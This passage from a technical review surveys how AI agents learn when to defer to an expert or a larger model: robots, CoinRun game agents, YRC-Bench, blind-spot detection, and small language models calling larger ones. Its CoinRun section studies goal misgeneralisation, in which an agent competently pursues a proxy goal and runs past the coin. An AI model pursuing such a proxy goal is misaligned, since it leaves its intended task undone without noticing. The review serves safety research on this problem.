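| Planner | 11.1% | 87.7% |
| People | 12.3% | 81.6% |
| Planner, 20% random moves | 11.8% | 84.0% |
| Planner, 40% random moves | 12.0% | 80.2% |
| Planner, 80% random moves | 19.9% | 61.8% |

The gap between the planner and the people is only eight searches, so it could partly be chance. But many of the failures with human help happened because people ended the search when they could see the object, although the robot was still more than a metre away. Ending the search is the only move in this task that can't be undone. The corrupted planner's mistakes were random navigation moves, which the robot can usually undo on the next step. The good results with the corrupted planner are therefore weak evidence about experts who misunderstand the task or whose mistakes do lasting damage.

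The policy called the worst planner almost twice as often as the good one. It had trained only with a good expert, so it had not learned to rely less on a bad one. The robot probably stayed in difficulty for longer, so the policy kept calling. Singh and colleagues mention a related problem, that the frozen agent may ask for help repeatedly from the same state because it cannot learn from the expert's moves.

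The policy transfers to new homes of the same kind. Training it on only six scenes reduced the success rate by two percentage points at the same deferral rate. But the test homes came from the same simulator as the training homes, so these results are little evidence of how well the policy would transfer to a different type of building.

Training also takes a lot of the expert's time. If the policy defers on a tenth of its 15 million training steps, the expert makes 1.5 million moves. A person making one move per second would need over 400 hours.

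### What later work changed

Igbinedion (2023), in *Learning When to Ask for Help*, kept the frozen navigator and the simulated planner but trained the deferral policy for only 250,000 steps, rewarding success and progress towards the goal. The robot was given the distance and direction of its destination and had to find a way there. Without help it arrived 52% of the time. With a moderate penalty for calling the expert, it arrived 91% of the time and the expert took 30% of the moves. Doubling the penalty's weight reduced these figures to 62% and 13%. The penalty is multiplied by how unsure the policy is about whether to call, so in principle a policy that is certain it should call incurs no penalty.

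Igbinedion then tested the policy, without further training, in a virtual copy of a university basement, with a real person as the expert. The robot reached its goal in 1 of 14 episodes alone and in 13 of 14 with the expert making 23% of the moves. The change of surroundings was much bigger than the one Singh and colleagues tried, but the test used only one expert, who already knew the building.

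Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, trained a robot to ask the user yes-or-no questions instead of handing over control. The robot had to fetch "the cup" in a home with several cups, where only the user knew which one was meant. They trained the whole agent, and with a reward for success alone, it never asked a question and never succeeded. Adding rewards for intermediate goals gave 35% success in new scenes. When a language model with access to the simulator's data also rewarded each useful question, success rose to 90%, and to 65% on new tasks that needed more questions. The sparse reward in the object search probably worked because the frozen agent could already finish half the searches. Ramrakhya and colleagues also trained a separate policy for each limit on the number of questions, which the preference input makes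 unnecessary.

*PACT* (2026), which concerns robots that assist the same user over several days, goes further and scores every decision to ask or stay silent. If $c$ is the cost of asking, a needed question earns $1-c$ and an unnecessary one $-c$. Staying silent earns 1 when that is correct and $-1$ when it is not. If the chance that a question is needed is $u$, asking earns $u-c$ on average and silence earns $1-2u$, so the robot should ask when

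$$u > \frac{1+c}{3}.$$

With $c = 0.2$, the threshold is 40%. Feedback on each decision removes the problem of working out which call made the episode succeed, but someone has to label whether each call was needed.

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) most directly address the simulated expert's two weaknesses, its near-perfection and its constant presence in training. They trained a policy on records of 134 simulated explorations, supplemented with simulated help modelled on 27 real operators, both novices and experts, so no expert had to be present during training. The network also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much would follow from human help. The policy loses a point for an alert if the help achieves nothing, or if nobody responds and the robot makes progress anyway. It earns at least six points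 for an alert followed by useful help.

Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot in three ten-minute sessions each, while also checking the objects it detected. When the robot raised an alert, they could send it to a point on the map or ignore the alert. The robot explored 678 square metres on average with the learned policy, 596 with a rule that raised an alert whenever it stopped making progress, and 569 with no alerts. The learned policy raised 10.7 alerts per session, compared with 17 for the rule. Participants reported the lowest workload with the learned policy.

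Jiang and colleagues compared their policy with stronger alternatives only in simulation. One alternative applied fixed thresholds to the same two predictions. With simulated novices as helpers, the robot covered 217 square metres under the learned policy and 205 under the fixed thresholds. Much of the gain over the simple rule may therefore come from predicting whether help will work, and a smaller part from learning the whole sequence of decisions from reward.

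## Video-game agents that ask for help in unfamiliar situations

The household robot's deferral policy had access to its expert throughout training, and Singh and colleagues tested it in homes much like the ones it had trained in. An agent in use may have neither advantage. Video games are a convenient way to study such agents, because researchers can change one thing about a game after training and see whether the agent asks for help.

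### A coin that moves

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game for measuring how well agents play levels they did not see in training. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right, avoiding obstacles that kill it on contact. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin. A level ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps.

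In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on this game and then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still crossed the levels competently, but it tended to run past the coin to the right-hand end. Running right had led to the coin in every training level, so pursuing either goal had earned the same reward. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a proxy goal that coincides with the intended goal in training but not in use. Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from capability failures, in which the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level.

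An agent that ignores the coin still collects it quite often, because many coins lie in its path. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the small difference may arise only because the first agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. The share of coins collected is therefore a poor measure of whether an agent is pursuing them.

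More varied training can fix this problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere. But the designer has to know in advance to vary the coin's position. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, argues that nobody can do this for every situation an agent might meet. His example is a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface and now finds a vase in the way. The robot's training data are consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral, so it can't work out the answer from that data and needs to ask somebody.

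### Asking for one move at a time

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested several ways for a CoinRun agent to decide when to ask for help. They trained the agent using PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, with the coin always on the right. The mentor was a second agent trained the same way, but with the coin in random places. In test levels where the coin had been moved, the mentor made a single move whenever the agent asked for help, and then the agent resumed control.

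Trinh and colleagues did not penalize the agent for asking for help, reasoning that the burden of helping and the harm from mistakes vary too much between applications for any one penalty to be representative. Instead, they plotted average reward against the deferral rate, which here means the share of steps on which the mentor chose the move. If the agent earns more reward with one test than with another at every deferral rate, the first test is better whatever the penalty.

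Five of their tests used the agent's output. A policy network gives each action a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. In four of the tests, the agent asked for help when one value fell below a threshold: the highest probability, the highest logit, the probability of the action it had picked, or the logit of that action. The fifth test used entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the actions, and the agent asked for help when entropy was above a threshold.

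They set the thresholds using the original levels. For example, they recorded the highest probability at every step and used the 20th percentile as one threshold, so that the agent would ask for help on 20% of ordinary steps. In use, each percentile gave almost exactly the corresponding deferral rate, which suggests that moving the coin did not make the agent much less confident overall.

The agent earned more with each of the five tests than it did without help, even when it asked very rarely, and there was no significant difference between the tests. But most of its requests came too late, at the right-hand wall after it had run past the coin, and it rarely asked when the coin came into view. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent became unsure only when the level failed to end as usual.

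They therefore tried to detect the unusual picture directly, with a method called Deep SVDD. It trains a neural network $\phi$ to map ordinary observations to points close to a centre $c$, and scores a new observation $x$ by its distance from that centre:

$$\text{novelty}(x) = \lVert \phi(x) - c \rVert^2.$$

The agent asks for help when the score is high. One version computed the score from the raw image, and another computed it from the features that the agent's own network produces just before it picks a move. The feature version did clearly better than the thresholds on the agent's output, and the image version did only slightly better.

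Trinh and colleagues then had the agent ask for help at random, with the same fixed probability at every step. This did significantly better than all five thresholds on the agent's output and about as well as novelty detection. They suspect it works because it spreads the requests over the whole level, so the mentor can steer the agent towards the coin before the agent has passed it. Help at the wall is probably less useful in this set-up, because the agent gets control back after one move and can walk straight back to the wall. With the feature version of Deep SVDD, the agent also asked throughout the level, but Trinh and colleagues found no link between its requests and the appearance of the coin.

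To see how much better an agent could do, the researchers trained two deferral policies by reinforcement learning directly on the levels with moved coins, with the mentor available. Nobody could train this way for a truly unforeseen situation, so these policies only show what is possible. Both did far better than the agents in every other test. They also beat the mentor playing alone, which can happen when the agent is better than the mentor at some steps.

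The policy that received the image asked for help on 11.4% of steps with the coin in view and never when it was absent. The other policy, which received only the agent's internal features, asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% of steps without it. It tended to ask near ledges, where the agent has to decide whether and how far to jump. Many of the coins in its training levels were on ledges, so asking there worked well even without information about the coin.

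Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal features do not represent the coin at all, which would explain why no test based on those features detects when the coin appears. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from what one policy learned to do with the features. Training a classifier to predict the coin's position from the features would be a more direct check.

They also conclude more broadly that PPO fails to capture parts of the world that are not immediately relevant to reward. But the mentor is also a PPO agent, and it learned to go for the coin wherever it was, so PPO can evidently learn about the coin when the reward depends on it. The problem is that a designer who doesn't foresee a change has no reason to make the reward depend on whatever will later matter.

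### Handing over the rest of the level

Plaut also describes a follow-up study from his group by Czempin and colleagues (2026), in which the mentor keeps control until the end of the level once the agent asks for help. The agent can therefore ask at most once per level and cannot undo the mentor's moves. Plaut's reason for this design is that in high-stakes work a mentor should take over whenever there is substantial uncertainty.

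The baseline in this study is to decide at the start of each level, with probability $p$, whether to hand the whole level to the mentor. If $J_{\text{agent}}$ and $J_{\text{mentor}}$ are the average returns of the two playing alone, the baseline earns

$$J(p) = (1-p)\,J_{\text{agent}} + p\,J_{\text{mentor}},$$

which is a straight line when plotted against the deferral rate. For this baseline, the deferral rate is the share of levels handed over. A test beats the line if it directs its requests towards levels in which the agent would otherwise miss the coin.

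Every method's average return is between about 8 and 10. If the coin is worth 10 points, as in the earlier study, the agent already collected it in roughly four out of five levels without help, so even a perfect test could add less than two points. The agent in the 2023 experiment collected it in only 59% of levels, so the levels or the agents must have differed.

The follow-up also included an ensemble test, in which researchers train several networks separately and the agent asks for help when their outputs disagree.

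| Test | When the agent asks | Mentor makes one move (2024) | Mentor keeps control (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest action probability | It falls below a threshold | Worse than random asking at each step | One of the two best |
| Ensemble | The networks disagree | Not included | No better than random handover at the start |
| Deep SVDD | The observation is far from the training data | About as good as random asking at each step | No better than random handover at the start |
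| Random, at each step | With a fixed probability | As good as the best realistic test | One of the two best |
| Random, at the start of a level | With a fixed probability | Not included | The baseline |

"Random" refers to different rules in the two studies. In the 2024 study, it meant asking with a fixed probability at each step. Czempin and colleagues called that rule the heuristic and used "random" for the decision at the start of the level. Asking at a fixed rate per step was therefore among the best realistic options in both studies.

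According to Plaut, the novelty detectors failed because researchers usually build them to detect much more obvious changes than a small yellow object in a new place. Trinh and colleagues make a similar point about the image version of Deep SVDD, noting that the coin takes up very few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters. A novelty score also measures how unusual an observation is as a whole, regardless of which parts matter for the task, so a level with rare scenery could get a higher score than one with a misplaced coin.

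The ensemble probably fails for another reason. All its networks learned from levels where running right was enough, so they are likely to agree on running right even when it is wrong. Disagreement between them would more often indicate a difficult jump.

### Why asking late was good enough

If the agent asks with probability $q$ at each step, the chance that it has asked within $t$ steps is

$$1-(1-q)^t.$$

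Suppose $q = 0.005$. An agent that happens to meet the coin and finishes in 60 steps has a 26% chance of having asked for help by then. An agent that misses the coin and stands at the wall until time runs out at 1,000 steps has a more than 99% chance. The rule therefore mostly hands over levels in which the agent is failing, because those last longer, even though it uses no information about the coin, the picture or the agent's confidence.

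This probably also explains why the test based on the highest action probability did so much better in the follow-up. An agent that becomes unsure at the wall asks for help late. A mentor that keeps control can still walk back and fetch the coin, but one that makes only a single move can't help much.

Both explanations hold only if missing the coin does no lasting harm. An agent can usually go back for it, and *CoinRun* describes one, trained by a different method, that does so where the standard agent stays stuck. Plaut acknowledges that asking at a fixed rate works only because the wrong goal is neutral in this game, and says that an actively harmful goal would be more concerning. He also calls the success of all the methods moderate at best.

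The same arithmetic applies if the wall is dangerous. Suppose the agent reached it after 60 steps and suffered irreparable harm. With $q = 0.005$, it would have asked for help in time in only 26% of levels. Raising that to 90% takes a $q$ of about 0.038, but the agent would then also hand over nine in ten of the levels in which it was about to collect the coin at around the same time. Asking at a fixed rate would be barely better than giving the mentor 90% of levels at the start. To do better, the agent would have to recognise the misplaced coin when it saw it.

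### Learning to yield without meeting the expert

The CoinRun studies plot results for a range of thresholds, but anyone deploying an agent has to pick one beforehand. Danesh and colleagues built the benchmark YRC-Bench (yielding and requesting control) around this problem. In it, a novice agent and an expert share control of a body, such as a game character or a robot arm. At each step, the deferral policy decides which of them acts, so control can return to the novice after any step.

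The novice has already mastered a set of training tasks, and the test tasks are different. The designer of the deferral policy can use the novice and its training tasks, but not the test tasks or the expert. Even during testing, the policy gets no information about how the expert makes decisions. These restrictions represent cases where experts are too expensive to involve in training, or where there was no reason to involve them because the novice was already doing well.

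The benchmark has 19 environments from three collections. MiniGrid has mazes with keys and doors, Procgen has video games, and CLIPort has tasks in which a simulated robot arm follows written instructions. The test tasks include larger mazes, harder game levels and blocks in different colours. CoinRun is one of the games, but its test levels differ from the training levels in difficulty, so the benchmark mostly tests whether an agent can recognise the limits of its ability. It is less useful for studying agents that skilfully pursue the wrong goal.

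Danesh and colleagues score a deferral policy by the task reward minus the penalty described earlier, a fraction $\alpha$ of the expert's average reward per step, each time the expert acts. If $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the task reward at step $t$, the score for that step is

$$r_t = R(s_t,a_t) - \alpha\,\bar R \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{the expert acts at step } t], \qquad \bar R = \frac{\bar G}{\bar L}.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the expert acts and 0 otherwise. $\bar G$ is the expert's average total reward on the test tasks, and $\bar L$ is its average number of steps. If an expert earns 9 points in 90 steps on average, then $\bar R = 0.1$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, each step by the expert reduces the agent's reward by 0.05, so an agent that always defers to the expert earns 4.5 points on average.

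Different users will have different values of $\alpha$ in mind, so the benchmark runs each policy at several values, plots the average score against $\alpha$, and reports the area under the curve. For a policy that behaves the same way at every $\alpha$, this area has a simple meaning. Let $G$ be its average task reward and $n$ the average number of steps taken by the expert. Its score is then $G - \alpha \bar R n$, and the area between $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$ is

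$$\int_0^1 \big(G - \alpha \bar R n\big)\,d\alpha = G - \tfrac{1}{2}\bar R n.$$

This is the score at $\alpha = 0.5$. An expert who does everything gets half of $\bar G$, while a novice who never asks keeps all of its own reward. Always deferring therefore ranks above never deferring only if the novice earns less than half as much as the expert. A hospital or a nuclear plant would probably accept much more help than this score favors, so the policy with the largest area may not be best for a particular user.

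### A rehearsal with a weakened agent

To choose a threshold without the expert or the test tasks, Danesh and colleagues rehearse the test with substitutes. The procedure has five steps.

1. They start with the fully trained novice, which does well on the training tasks.
2. They train another agent with the same algorithm on only a few of those tasks, so that it does badly on the full set.
3. They let this weakened agent play the part of the novice. The fully trained novice plays the part of the expert, since it really is the more competent of the two on the training tasks.
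4. They run each candidate deferral rule with this pair on the training tasks and calculate the area under the curve. For a confidence threshold, the candidates are percentiles of the weakened agent's confidence scores.
5. They take the rule with the highest score and use it in the real test, with the real novice and the real expert.

For the rehearsal to be faithful, the weakened agent should do about as badly on the training tasks as the novice will do on the test tasks, so the designer needs some idea of how badly the novice will do. Danesh and colleagues consider this a minimal assumption, arguing that nobody could predict a policy's performance without knowing anything about how the test differs from training.

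In practice they accepted a loose match, and excluded environments where they could not achieve even that. They had seen the rehearsal perform poorly in many of those environments. The remaining 19 therefore favour the method, and a designer's new task could well belong with the excluded ones.

Two agents can fail to the same degree but in different ways. A weakened agent fails because it has had too little practice, so it may well have low confidence when it fails. The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin is almost as confident as usual. A threshold that works for an inexperienced agent could therefore miss nearly all the mistakes of an agent that has learned the wrong goal.

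### Results over the 19 environments

The candidate rules included thresholds on the novice's action probabilities and logits, novelty detection with Deep SVDD, and asking at random with a probability chosen in the rehearsal. For comparison, Danesh and colleagues also ran policies that always deferred, never deferred, or deferred with probability 0.5 at each step. *YRC-Bench* (2025), the journal version of the paper, counts the methods differently from the February 2025 version, so the general pattern in the earlier results is more informative than the exact tallies.

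No single method was best in more than a few environments, but in most of them the best method was a rule tuned in the rehearsal. This suggests the rehearsal is useful where a designer can set it up. Random asking again did surprisingly well and beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. In the February results, thresholds on the novice's output generally did better than Deep SVDD, most clearly in the video games and the robot-arm tasks. Danesh and colleagues advise designers not to assume that complex novelty detection is better for safety.

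Reinforcement-learned policies with access to the test tasks and the real expert serve as an upper bound. They did substantially better than the simple rules in about half of the environments, and the gap was often large in the video games and robot-arm tasks.

Danesh and colleagues then tried to find out why the simple rules perform worse. Each method has one part that proposes candidate policies and another that picks one of them, and the team replaced these parts one at a time. Picking the threshold with full access to the test conditions, instead of in the rehearsal, made little difference in most environments, though CoinRun and another game, *Bossfight*, were exceptions. Proposing policies by reinforcement learning on the test tasks made a large difference. The researchers conclude that the rules' main weakness is their simplicity, since a threshold on a single number can't express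 a complicated strategy for sharing control.

This may be right, but the reinforcement-learned policies are more flexible than a threshold and were also trained on the test tasks with the real expert. Some of their advantage must come from that training. Testing a flexible policy trained only in the rehearsal would separate the two effects. Such a policy could do worse than a simple threshold, because it has more ways to adapt to peculiarities of the weakened agent that the real novice doesn't share. The February version left training policies without access to the test for future work, so its results show what reinforcement learning can achieve when the expert and the new tasks are available, as they were for the household robot, but not that it beats a threshold when neither is.

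The upper bound is still relevant to an agent that keeps learning after deployment, because such an agent does encounter the new tasks and the expert, though its early mistakes have real consequences. Danesh and colleagues suggest applying their results on inputs, which favoured giving the policy the raw observation, to such agents.

### Blind spots from missing features

Raw observations can help only if they contain the feature that matters. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car trained in a simulator that has no ambulances or fire engines. On a real road, the car represents a scene the same way with or without an ambulance. It will drive on confidently when it should pull over, and more practice in the same simulator won't change that.

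They define a blind spot as a state, as the agent represents it, in which the agent's learned action is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that look the same to it. Let $x$ be the state as the agent sees it, $\pi(x)$ the action it takes there, and $S(x)$ the set of real states that it cannot tell apart from $x$. Then $x$ is a blind spot if

$$\exists\, s \in S(x) \text{ such that } \pi(x) \text{ is unacceptable in } s.$$

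No confidence score computed from $x$ can separate the situations in $S(x)$, since the score is the same for all of them. At best, an agent can know how often its action is wrong across the set. Suppose an ambulance is present in one of every hundred scenes that look like an ordinary road, and driving on is right in the other ninety-nine. Under the earlier rule for a single decision, with an expert who is always right and a penalty of 0.2 for calling, deferring is worthwhile only if $0.01\,(1+L) > 0.2$. This means the loss from a mistake, $L$, must exceed 19 times the reward for a right action. If it does, the car should call in all hundred scenes to get help with one of them. Otherwise, it should drive on in all of them, including the one with the ambulance.

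Changing the car's driving policy can't remove this problem either, because whatever the car does in $x$ it also does in every other scene that looks the same. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore leave the driving policy unchanged and train a separate model to predict which states are blind spots, so the agent can ask for help there. An oracle, which may be a person, sees the real state and provides the training labels.

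The oracle can give these labels by watching the agent and stopping it whenever it is about to do something unacceptable. One correction proves that the state is a blind spot, but a state could still be a blind spot after any number of acceptable actions. In the road example, the chance of watching a hundred scenes without seeing an ambulance is $0.99^{100}$, about 37%.

The oracle can also perform the task while the agent records where it would have acted differently. This may take less effort than constant monitoring, but the labels are less reliable, since two different actions can both be acceptable. A skilled driver may also never enter the situations where the agent would make its worst mistakes, so the agent gets no labels for them.

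The method first estimates how noisy the labels are and combines those for the same state. It then trains a classifier to predict blind spots in states the oracle has not covered, with extra weight on the known blind spots because they are rare. Finally, it calibrates the predictions so that a designer can weigh the chance of an error against the burden of asking for help. In two simple games with a simulated oracle, the method predicted blind spots better than the baseline methods, and the agent could use the predictions to ask for help selectively and avoid errors.

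All of this assumes, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues state, that blind spots are correlated with features the agent can observe. A car with no concept of an ambulance may still detect a large vehicle of an unusual colour and can learn to ask for help when it does. The deferral policy that asked for help near ledges in CoinRun used the same kind of indirect cue. If nothing the agent observes is correlated with the missing feature, the model can learn only how common the mistakes are overall.

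The coin is a milder case than the ambulance because it was in the image. The agent's network had apparently discarded it, but a deferral policy with access to the image could learn to react to it. If a sensor never records the relevant feature, no policy can recover it. This limitation also applies to formal guarantees. An agent that transfers what it has learned between similar states, as in Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2026), *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, needs a measure of similarity that can distinguish states that differ in the relevant feature.

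When the agent's inputs lack the feature, something with other inputs has to start the handover. Ramakrishnan and colleagues mention that the oracle could be another machine with complementary sensors. A lidar, which measures distances with laser light, complements a camera because only the lidar detects three-dimensional shape and only the camera detects colour.

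## Small language models that learn to call larger ones

A small language model and a large one read the same text, so the large one has no extra sensor to offer. It is simply right more often, and it costs much more to run. The aim of training the small one to call it is to keep most of the large model's accuracy while using it for a small fraction of the text or steps. (Papers on language models usually call this delegation.)

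### Calling for help and routing

A router is a separate program that reads each question and sends all of it to one model. It has to choose before any model has attempted the question, and if it chooses a large model, that model also does the easy parts. A small model that can call a larger one can start on the question, pass on one difficult part and then carry on. It can also choose when to call, but *Trajectory-Triggered Sparse Collaborative Decoding* (2026) describes a trade-off: an early call can change more of the answer, but there is less evidence by then that the small model needs help.

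Some routers decide more than once per question. Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Uno-Orchestra*, trained a model to split tasks into parts and assign each part to one of nine commercial models. The main practical difference is where the deferral policy is stored. A designer can retrain a router without touching the models it chooses between. A model that calls for help holds its deferral policy in the same weights as its skill at the task, so it needs no second model to make the decision, but a new small model needs its own training. (ReDAct, a system for agents, avoids this training by deferring whenever the small model's uncertainty crosses a threshold.)

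### A call that names its length

In *RelayLLM*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters to call a model of 8 billion on mathematics problems. The small model calls the large one by writing a command that includes the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the large model should write, such as 300. The system then pauses the small model and gives the large model the question and everything written so far, except the command. The large model writes that many tokens, or fewer if it reaches the end of the answer, and the small model continues from there.

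An untrained model may never write such a command, and reinforcement learning can't reward something that never happens. The researchers therefore began with a supervised warm-up. They collected the small model's answers, inserted commands at random positions with lengths from one token to several thousand, and trained the model to reproduce the result. The text after each command was still the small model's own, so the warm-up taught the model how to write a command but not when a call would help.

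For the next stage, they kept only questions that the large model answered correctly in at least half of ten attempts. They then used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm from the company DeepSeek. As *A Brief Overview* (2026) explains, it needs no second network to estimate how much reward to expect. Like the method that Fang and colleagues used, it compares several responses to the same question, but it also divides by the standard deviation of their rewards. Huang and colleagues sampled eight responses per question. If response $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its relative reward, or advantage, is

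$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8) + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Further terms limit how far the model can move from its previous and original versions. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the effect of a penalty.

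Let $\rho$ be the share of a response's tokens that the large model wrote. The simpler of the two rewards that Huang and colleagues tried is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus $\rho$. The other depends on how the whole group did:

- If at least one response is right without a call, the small model can solve the question. A right answer without a call earns 1.5, a right answer with a call earns $1-\rho$, and a wrong answer earns 0.
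- If only responses with calls are right, the question needs the large model. The right ones earn $1-\rho$, and every response without a call loses a point.
- If no response is right, those with a call earn $\rho$ and the others earn 0.

### One group of eight answers

Suppose five of the eight responses contain no call, and the large model wrote 10% of each of the other three. The table shows the advantages for four possible outcomes. In the first three outcomes, all the responses with calls are right.

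| Outcome | Advantage if right without a call | Advantage if wrong without a call | Advantage with a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four of the five without calls are right | +0.83 | −2.19 | −0.38 |
| One of the five without calls is right | +1.75 | −0.94 | +0.67 |
| None of the five is right | – | −0.77 | +1.29 |
| All eight responses are wrong | – | −0.77 | +1.29 |

Calling becomes more likely when responses with calls earn more on average than those without. If the small model is right with probability $p$ and the large model is always right, this happens when $1.5p < 1-\rho$, or $p < 0.6$ for $\rho = 0.1$. In the second row, for example, one of the five independent answers was right, so the question is scored as solvable by the small model alone, but calling still becomes more likely.

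With a reward of 1 instead of 1.5 for independent success, the threshold would be 0.9. Consistent with this, removing the bonus in the experiments raised the large model's share of tokens from 1.07% to 4.10% and hardly changed accuracy.

The last two rows are identical, although calls earned 1.9 points more than independent answers in one case and only 0.1 more in the other. When a group contains just two different rewards, dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the gap's size. A small reward for a failed call therefore pushes the model towards calling as strongly as the reward for a successful call does. The same applies to penalties. If all eight answers are right under the simpler reward and the large model wrote 1% of three of them, those three get an advantage of −1.29. This probably helps explain why the trained models call so rarely.

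The large model can usually solve the questions that Huang and colleagues kept, so a group without a right answer may just have made too few calls or asked for too little text. Rewarding failed calls therefore need not contradict the rule that deferring is pointless when the fallback fails too. When they removed this reward, accuracy fell by two percentage points. When they kept it but stopped filtering out the hardest questions, the share of tokens from the large model tripled and accuracy fell slightly, as one would expect if calls kept earning rewards on questions that even the large model couldn't solve.

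### What one per cent of the tokens achieved

The results below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks for the model with 1.7 billion parameters. CITER is a baseline in which a separate network chooses which model generates each token.

| System | Accuracy | Share of tokens from the large model |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 42.5% | 0% |
| Small model, trained with GRPO without calls | 44.1% | 0% |
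| CITER | 46.8% | 1.34% |
| RelayLLM, simpler reward | 49.3% | 0.43% |
| RelayLLM, group-dependent reward | 49.5% | 1.07% |
| RelayLLM, every call fixed at 500 tokens | 51.2% | 5.37% |
| Large model | 54.1% | 100% |

RelayLLM closes about 60% of the accuracy gap between the small and large models. The group-dependent reward improves accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points over the simpler reward and uses two and a half times as many tokens from the large model, so most of the benefit doesn't require the more complicated design. Fixed calls of 500 tokens give still higher accuracy, so the model that chooses its own call lengths saves tokens partly by giving up accuracy.

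When calls are blocked after training, the group-dependent version averages about 44%, the same as the model trained without calls, so its extra accuracy seems to come from calling the large model. But blocking a command the small model has learned to rely on may disrupt its answers, so this comparison could understate what it learned.

A reward that checks only the final answer can also reinforce a call that led to the right answer by coincidence. Huang and colleagues give an example where the task is to find the sum of the squares of a list of positive integers. The integers add up to 30, their only mode is 9, and their median is an integer that isn't in the list. The small model calls the large one for 300 tokens, the large one tries several lists, and the small one chooses 9, 9, 1, 3 and 8. The squares of these numbers add up to the right answer, 236, but their median is 8, which is in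 the list. The list 5, 7, 9 and 9 meets all the conditions, and its squares also add up to 236.

### EdgeWise: deferring single steps of a coding task

A coding agent works in steps, such as reading a file, editing it or running a test. *EdgeWise* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, to choose at each step between acting itself and calling a large model over the internet. The large model receives the task history and produces that one step.

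The researchers first handed randomly chosen steps to the large model. When it took 40% of the steps, success varied a lot depending on which ones it got. Across 2,400 runs, success correlated most strongly with giving it the steps that write or edit code, although the correlation was only 0.20.

For supervised training, GPT-5.5 solved tasks and marked the steps where it judged that a smaller model would need help. Because these marks were guesses, not records of where Qwen3.5-9B actually failed, Qwen3.5-9B could learn from them how to format a call but not reliably when to make one. After this stage, it solved 57.3% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, with \$53 of calls to GPT-5.5. After reinforcement learning, it solved 71.9% with \$57 of calls, so nearly all of the improvement came from using a similar budget better.

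The reward for a run is

$$R = V + \mathbf{1}[V=1]\,\frac{1}{1+0.1\,C},$$

where $V$ is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 otherwise, and $C$ is the number of calls. A successful run earns 2 points without calls, 1.5 with ten calls, and always more than 1. The first call is worth making if it raises the chance of success by about 5% of its current value, for example from 50% to 52.5%. Each later call reduces the reward by less. A failed run earns nothing however many calls it made, so this reward gives the model no reason to save calls on a task it will fail anyway. The user still has to pay for them.

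GRPO normally applies one advantage to a whole response, so it cannot separate a useful call from a wasted one in the same run. Shi and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4-mini review each finished run using written criteria based on their analysis of the random experiment. The model being trained gained extra advantage for calls that the reviewer labeled necessary and lost some for unnecessary or missed calls. Without this review, the trained model solved only 65.2% of tasks and made 9.0 calls per task instead of 5.8. It therefore learned much about where to call from those criteria, whereas the household robot learned only from its reward.

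The next table shows success on the first attempt and the total cost of calls, with GPT-5.5 as the large model. SWE-ReBench consists of software-repair tasks. MTRouter picks a model at each turn, and the separate judge is GPT-5.4-mini following the written criteria.

| What decides | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Bill | SWE-ReBench | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 19.1% | \$0 | – | – |
| Large model only | 74.2% | \$90 | 56.4% | \$201 |
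| Chance | 66.3% | \$74 | 50.0% | \$138 |
| MTRouter | 68.5% | \$74 | 48.2% | \$180 |
| Separate judge | 71.9% | \$59 | 55.5% | \$127 |
| Trained small model | 71.9% | \$57 | 58.2% | \$98 |

The percentages for Terminal-Bench fit a set of 89 tasks, so the trained small model solved two fewer than GPT-5.5 alone. The judge needed no training and did equally well there for two dollars more. Training made a larger difference on SWE-ReBench, where it cut the cost by almost a quarter. When the untrained Qwen3.5-9B acted as its own judge, success on Terminal-Bench fell to 50.6%, which agrees with other evidence that models judge their own reliability poorly.

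One control experiment is hard to interpret. Shi and colleagues first trained the small model to do the tasks better, then taught it the call format, and it scored 32.6%. They conclude that skill and the format are not enough without training on when to call. But the small model scored 57.3% after the same format training without the extra task training, so the added skill seems to have lowered the score, perhaps by making the model call the larger one too rarely.

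### SALMONN-duo: a voice assistant

In *SALMONN-DUO*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a voice assistant that can listen and speak at the same time. An 8-billion-parameter speech model holds the conversation. At the start of each reply, it either answers directly or calls a larger text model, saying a short filler sentence while it waits. The larger model is GPT-4o for factual questions and GPT-5.2 for customer-service tasks, which need tools such as a booking system.

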